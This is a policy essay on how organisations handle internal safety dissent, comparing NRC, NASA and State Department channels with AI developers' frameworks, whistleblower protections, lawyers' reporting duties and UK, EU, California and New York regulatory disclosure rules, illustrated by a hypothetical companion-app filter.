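The NRC keeps each case file for 30 years. When a case closes, it asks the employee whether management should consider publishing the file, but management decides. The agency's lawyers must agree before it voluntarily releases any record that contains legal advice. If a DPO concerns a document going to the commissioners who run the agency, staff must enclose the case file. Staff have also told the commissioners about non-concurrences. In a paper on the reactor inspection programme, for example, they described the alternative view they had considered.

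A DPO can expose an overly optimistic assumption. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a reactor whose owner wanted to keep it running for 62 days with a broken emergency generator. The owner's risk assessment assumed that all the other emergency equipment would work perfectly during that time, although its normal assessments allowed for a small chance of failure. The DPO panel called this unrealistic. The companion-app firm made a similar mistake when it tested a filter for teenagers on messages that sounded as if adults had written them.

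### What reviews of the NRC system found

Few employees use the process. NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and 24 decisions, and judged the process sound. The low count could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file.

The best evidence on fear of reprisal is a study by the NRC's own enforcement office, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 1994 survey, some employees had called filing a formal disagreement "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who said it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but about a third still thought that using the formal processes harmed a career. About 15% said they wouldn't use them, and 82% of those, or about one in eight of all employees, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

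Some people who had filed also reported lower performance ratings, reassignment or colleagues who shunned them. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that filing was the cause. The study concluded that the data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive.

*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) treats the study as proof that NRC employees fear retaliation for raising concerns. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had obtained the study through a freedom-of-information request. The NRC blacked out the number of dissenters who reported each kind of harm, because the group was so small that readers could have identified individuals. Lochbaum's conclusion is stronger than the published figures support, but fear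 can silence people even if their managers would never have punished them.

In another internal review of how to improve the system, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. People who had filed dissents mostly doubted that the process was effective, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about the time it took. Harrison recommended a quicker route for repeated or minor issues and an ombudsman-like mediator. He also looked for ideas at the US Food and Drug Administration, where a manager who decides against a recommendation has to explain why in a memo, and where survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible.

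In March 2026 the NRC sharply cut its target times for resolving DPOs. It now ranks each dispute by its importance to safety and aims to finish in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said past cases had been slow and many were "not all that safety significant". The changes follow an executive order and a 2024 law that told the agency to match its response to the safety significance of each dissent.

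Six months is too long for a software firm, so the NRC's shorter timetable will interest AI developers, but little evidence supports it. King cited two trials that averaged 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences on drafts. Under the 2023 rules, a DPO panel had 75 days for its report alone. Three weeks may be enough to check one test result, but it leaves little time to find independent experts on a complicated reactor fault.

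### Formal dissent at NASA

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew, investigators urged NASA to give engineers an authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA's system for handling dissent is now built around "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose job is to disagree with project managers when necessary. They guide a dissent through the system, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

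NASA defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges is not in the agency's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review promptly. An older NASA training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, describes the procedure. The two sides prepare a joint memo for the next level of management. The higher manager writes the decision on the memo, which goes to the dissenter and into the project's permanent record. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level up, and eventually to the NASA administrator. The manager must support their right to appeal.

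Technology firms could easily copy the joint memo. Two people who have to describe their disagreement in one document will often find that they disagree about less than they thought. A joint memo also makes it harder for a manager to give superiors a weak version of the other side's argument.

Even a good procedure can't force managers to listen. In 2024 NASA's first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule had serious technical problems, and NASA investigated. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that witnesses described yelling in meetings, people berating safety engineers, and a climate that ignored dissenting views. The NASA administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered the failures in decision-making and leadership more troubling than those in the hardware. NASA's formal dissent process was in force throughout, but an engineer who expects colleagues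 to shout at them may never start it.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

People often record their doubts where those doubts can't affect the decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the government watchdog group POGO, gives the example of the "Afghanistan Papers", interviews in which senior American diplomats and military officials admitted profound doubts about the war. They were speaking to an independent office studying what had gone wrong, and the public learned of their doubts only when the *Washington Post* published the interviews in 2019.

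The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send disagreements about foreign policy directly to senior officials. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, receives each message, passes it to the department's leaders and coordinates a reply. The rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals.

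In April 1971 the American consul in Dhaka, Archer Blood, and his colleagues sent a cable condemning Washington's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. The policy didn't change, and Blood lost his post. In 2017 about 1,000 officials signed a dissent against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go".

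In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly once American troops left, and it fell a month later. When a House committee demanded the cable, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if they expected Congress to read their messages. In 2023, after the committee threatened to hold him in contempt, the department let its leading members read a copy without the signatories' names. Removing names is a sensible compromise in a large embassy, but it would protect hardly anyone on a team of five evaluators.

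### Reporting a concern and getting it resolved

The Dissent Channel guarantees a reply, but the advisers who coordinate it needn't decide whether the policy should change. At the NRC, the person who answers has the power to change the disputed position and must rule on it. Many corporate hotlines don't guarantee a reply. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any government project to build human-level AI have a dissent channel that resolves safety concerns rather than only collecting them. A representative would speak for dissenters so that they could stay anonymous.

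A channel that only takes reports is still useful for suspected wrongdoing, since investigators may need to work without telling the person they suspect. But disputes over a test result need a decision. If the companion-app researcher reports the 12% figure to a hotline and hears nothing, the launch goes ahead as it would have without the hotline.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will detect and limit catastrophic risks. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that executive. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee could raise concerns about violations of the framework or its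 implementation. An internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions, overseen by a board committee. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relied on internal councils to review the company's models.

The Anthropic and OpenAI provisions are mainly about rule-breaking. An evaluator who thinks colleagues followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. This is the most common kind of scientific disagreement, and it is the kind that arose at the companion-app firm, where the filter passed the official test. OpenAI's wording about implementation might cover such a complaint, but OpenAI did not promise the evaluator a reasoned decision or an appeal.

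*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which includes whether people inside the company can challenge management.

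Stelling and colleagues scored companies on some of the roles from which people could escalate disagreement. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, a team that checks the company's work independently of the managers who run it. The study also found that frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, which an evaluator would need to know to appeal a decision.

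These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from what its documents say. A small company might handle disagreement well without writing anything down. But outsiders often have only the published framework to judge by. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

OpenAI has a separate whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024 after a row over its non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also defend the company against them. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a campaign group, wants companies to publish how many complaints they receive and what happens to them.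 Those figures would help, although the NRC's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether a low number is good news.

### Whether a written warning makes a firm act

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues in *The 6D effect* that employees should put their warnings in writing because a company that ignores a written warning is more likely to lose in court. "6D" stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". He thinks even one email can make a company much more careful, especially if an employee sent it.

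To illustrate the incentive, suppose a fault would cost $2 million to repair and has a 2% chance of causing an injury that leads to a successful lawsuit. If a jury would award $50 million without proof that the firm knew about the fault, ignoring it has an expected cost of $1 million, so a firm that cared only about money wouldn't repair it. If a written warning would raise the award to $150 million, the expected cost becomes $3 million and the repair is cheaper.

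Lawyers worry about the same email for the same reason, and even a harmless email can be expensive to explain in court. The cheapest response is to keep warnings out of writing, which brings the expected cost of ignoring the fault back to $1 million without making anyone safer. Casper acknowledges that companies do this, and wants safety-focused firms to make it their policy to document all discussions of risk.

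In his examples, companies paid after a disaster but didn't become more cautious when they were warned. Ford's managers had been warned about the Pinto's fuel system and sold the car anyway, and the 1981 judgment against the company came too late to protect the people in the crash. He also cites a settlement over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which isn't a court finding of liability. He describes *Hardwick v. 3M*, a case about "forever chemicals", as a ruling against the company, but that is out of date. In November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the plaintiff couldn't trace the chemicals in his blood to the companies he had sued.

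Casper is probably right that a written warning gets more attention than a spoken one, and his advice protects employees whom a company might later blame. The lawyer's worry applies most to warnings that nobody answered. With the dissent record, the companion-app firm could show a jury that it had considered the slang result, given reasons and set a condition for stopping the launch. The record would badly hurt the firm's defense if the count came back at 70 and it launched anyway, but in that case the firm would deserve trouble in court.

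Keeping warnings out of writing doesn't remove the risk. A researcher can still testify about a spoken warning, and a company that had discouraged written ones would look as if it had something to hide.

### When a lawyer must go over a manager's head

An in-house lawyer may be the first senior person to learn that a manager has ignored a dissent. Because the lawyer's client is the company, the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted with changes, sometimes require the lawyer to act against a manager's wishes. Rule 1.13 applies when a lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, or plans to, in a way that could be attributed to the company and is likely to cause it substantial harm. The lawyer must then normally report the matter to higher management and, if it is serious enough, to the board.

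Suppose the product manager wants to advertise the companion app as "proven safe for teenagers". If counsel knows about the 12% and concludes that the claim would illegally deceive parents, the rule probably requires counsel to take the matter to the manager's superiors. The rule wouldn't apply to a launch that is merely unwise. Counsel may still tell the chief executive about the researcher's objection, and a good lawyer would, but lawyers' ethics rules don't require it, so they can't replace a dissent process for scientific disagreements.

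Lawyers have much less freedom to report concerns outside the company. If the board refuses to deal with a clear violation that is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially, Rule 1.13 lets the lawyer disclose what is necessary to prevent that injury. This permission doesn't cover lawyers hired to investigate the suspected violation or to defend the company against it, so it excludes the outside lawyers who would run a privileged investigation and who may know the most about the violation.

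Rule 1.6 separately allows a lawyer to disclose confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The official commentary gives the example of a company that has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The harm can be years away if the present threat is substantial. A lawyer could argue that a filter that misses teenagers' self-harm messages creates a similar threat, but might hesitate to risk their career on that argument when nobody knows how often the filter will miss them. California, where many technology firms are based, is stricter. Its version of Rule 1.6 allows such disclosures only to prevent a criminal act, and its version of Rule 1.13 doesn't let lawyers reveal confidences outside the company.

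Lawyers who represent public companies before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must also follow its Part 205 rules. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material breach of securities law or of managers' duties to the company must report it to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must normally go to the board's audit committee or another group of independent directors. The lawyer may also tell the SEC in limited cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. The rules protect investors, so they apply to a dangerous product mainly when the company misleads shareholders about it.

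### Protection for employees who go to a regulator

Employees who aren't lawyers have more freedom to report concerns outside the company. The former Meta researchers Sattizahn and Savage took their allegations to Congress and federal agencies. Whether an employer may punish someone for this depends on what they report and to whom.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most powerful AI models. They may report internally, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for dangers such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people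 or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, but the law does not require a ruling on the dispute.

SB 53 would give the companion-app researcher little protection. Their firm may not build its own models, and harm to individual teenagers wouldn't count as catastrophic. An older California law already protects employees who report violations internally or to the government, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. It would help if the researcher reasonably believed that the firm was breaking a law, such as one against deceptive advertising. They would be in a weak position if they believed only that the app was dangerous.

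Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as US law does for federal employees. They oppose making protection depend on a breach of company policy, because that would reward companies for having weak policies. Under such a rule, a researcher at the companion-app firm would be protected when reporting a missed 5% limit, but a researcher at a competitor with no limit would not be protected when reporting the same result. They also want a government office or hotline for such reports, since protection achieves little if the information doesn't reach someone who can act on it.

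A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would use a similar standard. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety or health. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. Someone dismissed for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

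The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wide range of EU law, including product safety and consumer protection. Employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. Employees may also go straight to a public authority. If an employer then punishes the employee, it must prove it had another reason.

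Whistleblower laws don't generally let employees hand over privileged documents. The EU directive leaves legal privilege in place. Britain's whistleblowing law doesn't protect people who disclose privileged information they received in the course of obtaining legal advice. In the United States, an employee who sends a privileged memo to a regulator doesn't waive the company's privilege unless they have the authority to. The agency may need lawyers who aren't on the case to screen the memo, which can delay the investigation. The SEC generally doesn't reward tips based on information obtained through privileged communications, unless the rules for lawyers would have allowed the disclosure.

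The researcher should therefore give a regulator the test results and leave out counsel's memo. If they believe the memo shows fraud, they can ask their own lawyer how to tell the regulator that it exists without revealing its contents, so that a judge can decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies. The dissent record makes this much easier because the researcher wrote it as part of ordinary safety work, and it puts the 12%, the product manager's reply and the date in one document without revealing legal advice. A researcher who raised the problem only in emails to in-house counsel would have to reconstruct these details from the test files and memory.

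## What the law already requires firms to tell regulators

Regulators don't depend entirely on whistleblowers, because the UK and the European Union require online platforms to assess their own risks and report what they find. The EU, California and New York also have rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. None of these laws requires a firm to volunteer that its own staff disagreed with an assessment, but some make it easier than others for a regulator to find out by asking.

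| Rules | Conclusions the firm must report | Supporting evidence | Internal disagreement | Privileged material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, risk assessments due since 2025 | Largest services send the regulator the full record and publish a summary; others send the record on request | Written record of "all aspects" of the assessment, plus whatever the regulator requires by formal notice | No duty to volunteer it, but the regulator can demand documents and question staff | Exempt |
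| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms since 2023 | Yearly risk assessment, safeguards and outside audit, with a public version | Supporting documents for at least three years, handed over on request | No duty to volunteer it; the head of compliance may warn the board | Unsettled, especially for in-house counsel |
| EU AI Act's code of practice, since August 2025 | A report on each covered model, justifying its release | Test results and samples with the report; other records on request | No duty to volunteer it, but available reports by outside evaluators go in | Unsettled |
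| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Public summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Unredacted copies of published documents for five years | No duty to volunteer it | Ordinary privilege law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published risk documents, disclosures to the state and incident reports | Modelled largely on California's law | No duty to volunteer it | Ordinary privilege law |

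Most of these rules would not apply to the companion-app firm. The Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI rules apply to companies that develop very large models. The British law has no minimum size, so it could apply if the app let teenagers share their chats with each other.

### The written record in the UK

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The Act requires a social media service to assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, how likely they are to encounter content that could harm them. The firm must keep an easily understandable written record of "all aspects" of each assessment, including how it did the work and what it found.

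Suppose the companion-app firm rates the risk from self-harm content as low because its filter met the 5% limit. If the team also used the slang test to judge the filter, the record should include the 12% result. But the Act doesn't mention disagreement, so the firm could report both miss rates, give its reasons for launching and leave out the researcher's objection. Ofcom would then know that the filter had a weakness, but not that someone who had tested it thought the launch should be delayed.

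Most services must keep the record but only have to send it to Ofcom on request. The largest must send Ofcom a full copy whenever they make or revise a record. Littlewood and Miah (2026), in *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, explain that this duty took practical effect after Ofcom published its list of those services on 10 July 2026. Category 1, the group with the most duties, includes Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Category 1 services had until October to give Ofcom their latest records and until November to put a summary of the findings in their terms of service. Large search engines had the same deadlines but could publish their summaries elsewhere.

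If a service appeals against its place on the list, these extra duties are suspended until a tribunal decides, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026). Meta is contesting WhatsApp's category, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*, so WhatsApp's summary may take longer to appear.

### What Ofcom can demand

Ofcom can learn much more by sending a formal information notice. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it require any information it needs for its online safety work, if the demand is proportionate. It can make a firm "obtain or generate" information, so it could order the companion-app firm to test the filter on a larger sample of slang. Its staff can also watch remotely as a firm demonstrates its algorithms.

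The notice must describe the information and say why Ofcom needs it, but Ofcom doesn't have to know that a particular document exists. A request for "any written objection to the risk ratings in this assessment" would cover the researcher's dissent record, and the firm could not lawfully withhold the record just because it was embarrassing.

Once Ofcom is investigating a possible breach, it can also require current and former employees to attend an interview and answer questions. It can appoint an outside expert to report on a firm at the firm's expense, and former staff must help with the report too. A researcher who objected only in a meeting could therefore still have to tell Ofcom about the objection.

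Ofcom can't use a notice to obtain information that a firm could withhold as privileged in legal proceedings, and interviewees can decline to reveal privileged information. This exemption is narrower than an American company might expect, because under *Three Rivers (No 5)* and *Waugh* it might not cover the researcher's email to in-house counsel or the assessment itself.

Ofcom can ask the firm to name a senior manager who can make sure it answers a notice properly. If the firm fails to answer or gives false information, that manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Failure to answer carries a fine, while knowingly or recklessly giving false information can mean up to two years in prison. The manager's liability doesn't extend to the quality of the original assessment.

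Once Ofcom has issued a notice requiring information, destroying or altering that information to keep it from Ofcom is also a crime, with the same maximum sentence. This probably wouldn't cover a lawyer who softened a draft months before any notice arrived, though Ofcom could ask for the original if the firm had kept it.

Meta, X and TikTok challenged these notices in court and lost on 30 October 2026. Ofcom had demanded detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users saw harmful posts before the companies acted. X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that the judges thought the companies had not sufficiently explained why the work would be so onerous. Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data* reports that they also rejected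 the argument that Ofcom must have a "specific task" in mind before requesting data. Meta still says the demands go beyond what is necessary.

The companies reasonably object that generating new statistics takes engineers away from other work. That objection would be much weaker against a request for a dissent record, which is a page or two long and already exists.

### Snapchat's risk ratings

A platform can save money by rating its risks too low, because the safety measures Ofcom recommends depend partly on those ratings. Ofcom had to deal with this problem in 2025, the first year of the new duties. It reviewed 104 assessments, more than 10,000 pages in all, and says it told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or further information, but Snapchat's revision wasn't good enough.

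Snap, which owns Snapchat, hadn't given an overall risk level for every kind of illegal content that the Act treats as a priority. According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances* (2026), some of the levels it did give may not have reflected how likely the content was to appear. Ofcom told Snap that it was considering enforcement. Snap's senior managers then promised a full review, and Ofcom offered "compliance remediation", a last chance to fix the assessment before a formal investigation.

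Snap reassessed its ratings across all the harms and sent a new record on 1 December 2025. Ofcom found "significant and meaningful change" and closed the matter on 15 January 2026, but stressed that it hadn't decided whether the new assessment complied with the law. Because of the reassessment, Snapchat now has to put a broad range of safety measures in place, which suggests the old ratings were too low.

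That is a good result for a regulator that imposed no fine. But Ofcom didn't publish the old or new ratings, so outsiders can't judge how much Snap changed them. It also didn't explain how Snap had arrived at the old ones, and there is no public evidence that lawyers influenced them. Ofcom could see much of the problem in the document itself, because some ratings were missing and others looked implausible. An omitted slang test would be harder to spot, since an assessment that reports only the 4% can look complete.

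Weak assessments were common. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that 69 of the 104 didn't name the person responsible for them, and that Ofcom found too little evidence behind the ratings, particularly the low ones. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, complained that one major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), it asked why Ofcom was failing to act.

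Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) warned that Ofcom would take enforcement action where providers hadn't made the necessary improvements. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025), a page it has kept updating, records formal requests in April 2026 to 30 providers for more than 70 assessments, due by the end of July.

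### Assessing a feature before launch

A platform must update its assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. In May 2026, Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature where shared content disappears after someone views it. On 6 October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the feature's risks beforehand.

Meta's spokesperson replied that the company had "conducted a risk analysis" and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to NDTV's *UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*. That could be true even if Meta did not produce the "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content and of harm to children that the Act requires. The written record should help to settle this, because it has to show how Meta did the work. If Ofcom decides that Meta broke the law, it can fine the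 company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has also been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, as part of its investigation into sexual deepfakes made with X's chatbot Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* reports that Ofcom has already found that the message board 4chan failed to carry out an adequate assessment. Several large platforms have promised to tell Ofcom whenever they update an assessment, which is more than the Act requires. TikTok said it would do so only where the law requires.

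### The EU's largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess "systemic risks" every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children. Firms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. If a platform of that size had produced the companion-app researcher's test results, they would be supporting documents, and a written objection to the conclusions probably would be too.

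The law also requires an independent compliance department. Its head must be a senior manager who is separate from the people who run the business and reports directly to the company's top management body. The head can't be removed without that body's approval. The head can warn the body about systemic risks or breaches of the law, so an objection can reach it without going through the product managers. But the company doesn't have to pass the warning on to the Commission, and the head doesn't have to support every researcher who disagrees with an assessment.

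An outside auditor checks each platform's compliance once a year. The platform pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It must then publish the assessment and the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public versions if it sends the Commission the complete versions and explains what it removed and why.

Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Pornhub argued in its latest assessment that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Both positions are public, so readers can compare them. Scott and Jahangir caution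 that such reports measure companies against the law's list of risks and don't show whether users are safe.

The Commission can test an assessment against evidence from outside the firm. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu hadn't properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general information about the industry rather than details of its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe goods, including baby toys. Test purchases work well for toys that anyone can order, but the Commission would find it harder to check an internal study of how a feed affects teenagers.

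Commission officials can demand information and inspect a company's premises. Outside an inspection, they can interview only people who consent, so an unwilling employee can refuse more easily than in a British investigation. But the Commission could read in-house counsel's comments on a draft if the *Akzo Nobel* rule extends to these investigations.

### Reports on AI models in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers for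 breaches from August 2026.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of release. They must explain how they decided to go ahead, why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin they left and what could make that judgement wrong. The report includes test results and random samples of the inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret them for itself. It is much closer to a dissent record than anything platforms must file in Britain, because it covers the reasons for the decision as well as the findings.

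But the code treats critics outside the company differently from critics inside it. Developers must include any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model, subject to confidentiality, but an employee who reached the same conclusion has no guarantee that it will be included. The code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and signatories must keep track of their key decisions, but they don't have to tell the AI Office who objected or why. A developer could accurately describe its decision process as "the safety committee reviewed the results and approved release" even if two of its five members had voted against release.

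The AI Office can ask for more documents and, in some circumstances, run its own tests. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Whether they could demand in-house counsel's comments on the model report depends on the same open question about *Akzo Nobel*.

### California and New York

American developers have fewer documents to hand over. California's SB 53 applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of the assessments they did under that framework and the results. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule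 they set. These summaries are confidential, but the requirement does not extend to the full assessments.

Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety or security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike the Online Safety Act, SB 53 has no regular system for demanding the test data behind a summary. In an investigation, the state's attorney general could use ordinary legal powers, subject to the usual limits of privilege.

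SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Dissent matters more under this rule than under the reporting duties. If a company wrote that "our experts found no serious risk" after its lead evaluator had warned of one in writing, the warning would be good evidence that the statement was misleading. A company that wrote "we judged the risk acceptable" could probably leave the warning out. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large company.

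New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They brought the law close to California's. The law firm Davis Polk says developers of the most powerful models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

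The amended law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies' internal records. It might eventually require more evidence than the statute does, but Hochul wanted a lighter and clearer law, which suggests that the department will start cautiously.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so a developer that stopped preparing its California or New York reports because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

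## Giving regulators sensitive material without losing protection in court

Reporting duties mostly don't cover privileged material, so a regulator who wants to read a firm's legal advice usually has to persuade the firm to share it. In the United States, sharing it normally waives the privilege against everyone, including families suing the firm, so even a cooperative firm has a reason to share less.

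Suppose a regulator asks the companion-app firm to explain its launch, and the firm has three useful documents:

- the slang test with its 12% miss rate, from the safety team's ordinary file
- a privileged memo in which counsel advises whether the firm may market the app as safe for teenagers
- a frank review of the firm's mistakes, which the safety team wrote without a lawyer after a parent complained

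Waiver matters only for the memo, because the test and the review were never privileged. A family that sues can obtain both in discovery whether or not the regulator has copies. The firm may still hesitate to send them, since the family's lawyers can ask for everything the regulator received. The firm may also decide not to write the next review. Laws that protect advice a firm already has often do little to encourage it to criticise itself in writing, and vice versa.

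### How American courts rejected selective waiver

Selective waiver would let the firm show the memo to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. The doctrine began with the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate suspected bribery and gave the lawyers' report to the SEC under subpoena. When another company sued Diversified and asked for the report, the court protected it. The court explained the new rule in a single paragraph, reasoning that a different ruling might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

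Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider the question has disagreed. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), Westinghouse had shown the SEC and the Justice Department its lawyers' findings on alleged bribes for a nuclear power contract. The Philippine government sued and sought the same papers. The Third Circuit ruled that Westinghouse had waived its protection, even though the Justice Department had agreed to keep the papers confidential. The court reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to speak openly to their lawyers, while selective waiver only encourages openness with the government.

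The telecoms company Qwest gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of protected documents during fraud investigations, and held back another 390,000. The agencies signed confidentiality agreements, but the exceptions were so wide that some of the documents became evidence in a criminal trial. In *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006), the Tenth Circuit rejected selective waiver, partly because Qwest had cooperated without it while shareholders were already suing. The Justice Department declined to take a side, which the judges saw as a sign that the government didn't need selective waiver. They also worried that employees would confide less in company lawyers if the company could easily share what they said with prosecutors.

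Qwest's cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems that companies will share privileged material without protection. These disputes reach court only when a company has handed something over, so the cases leave out companies that refused. Qwest might have released some of the 390,000 pages it withheld if they would have stayed privileged. It was also under criminal investigation, a much stronger reason to cooperate than a regulator's routine questions about an app.

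Judge Danny Boggs made the best case for selective waiver in a 2002 dissent in the Sixth Circuit. Without selective waiver, he argued, neither the government nor private plaintiffs will usually see a privileged document, so plaintiffs lose nothing if the government gets to read it. His argument is persuasive for a memo the firm would otherwise have kept to itself. However, selective waiver would also let a firm impress a regulator with advice that makes it look careful, while keeping that advice from the family best placed to challenge it.

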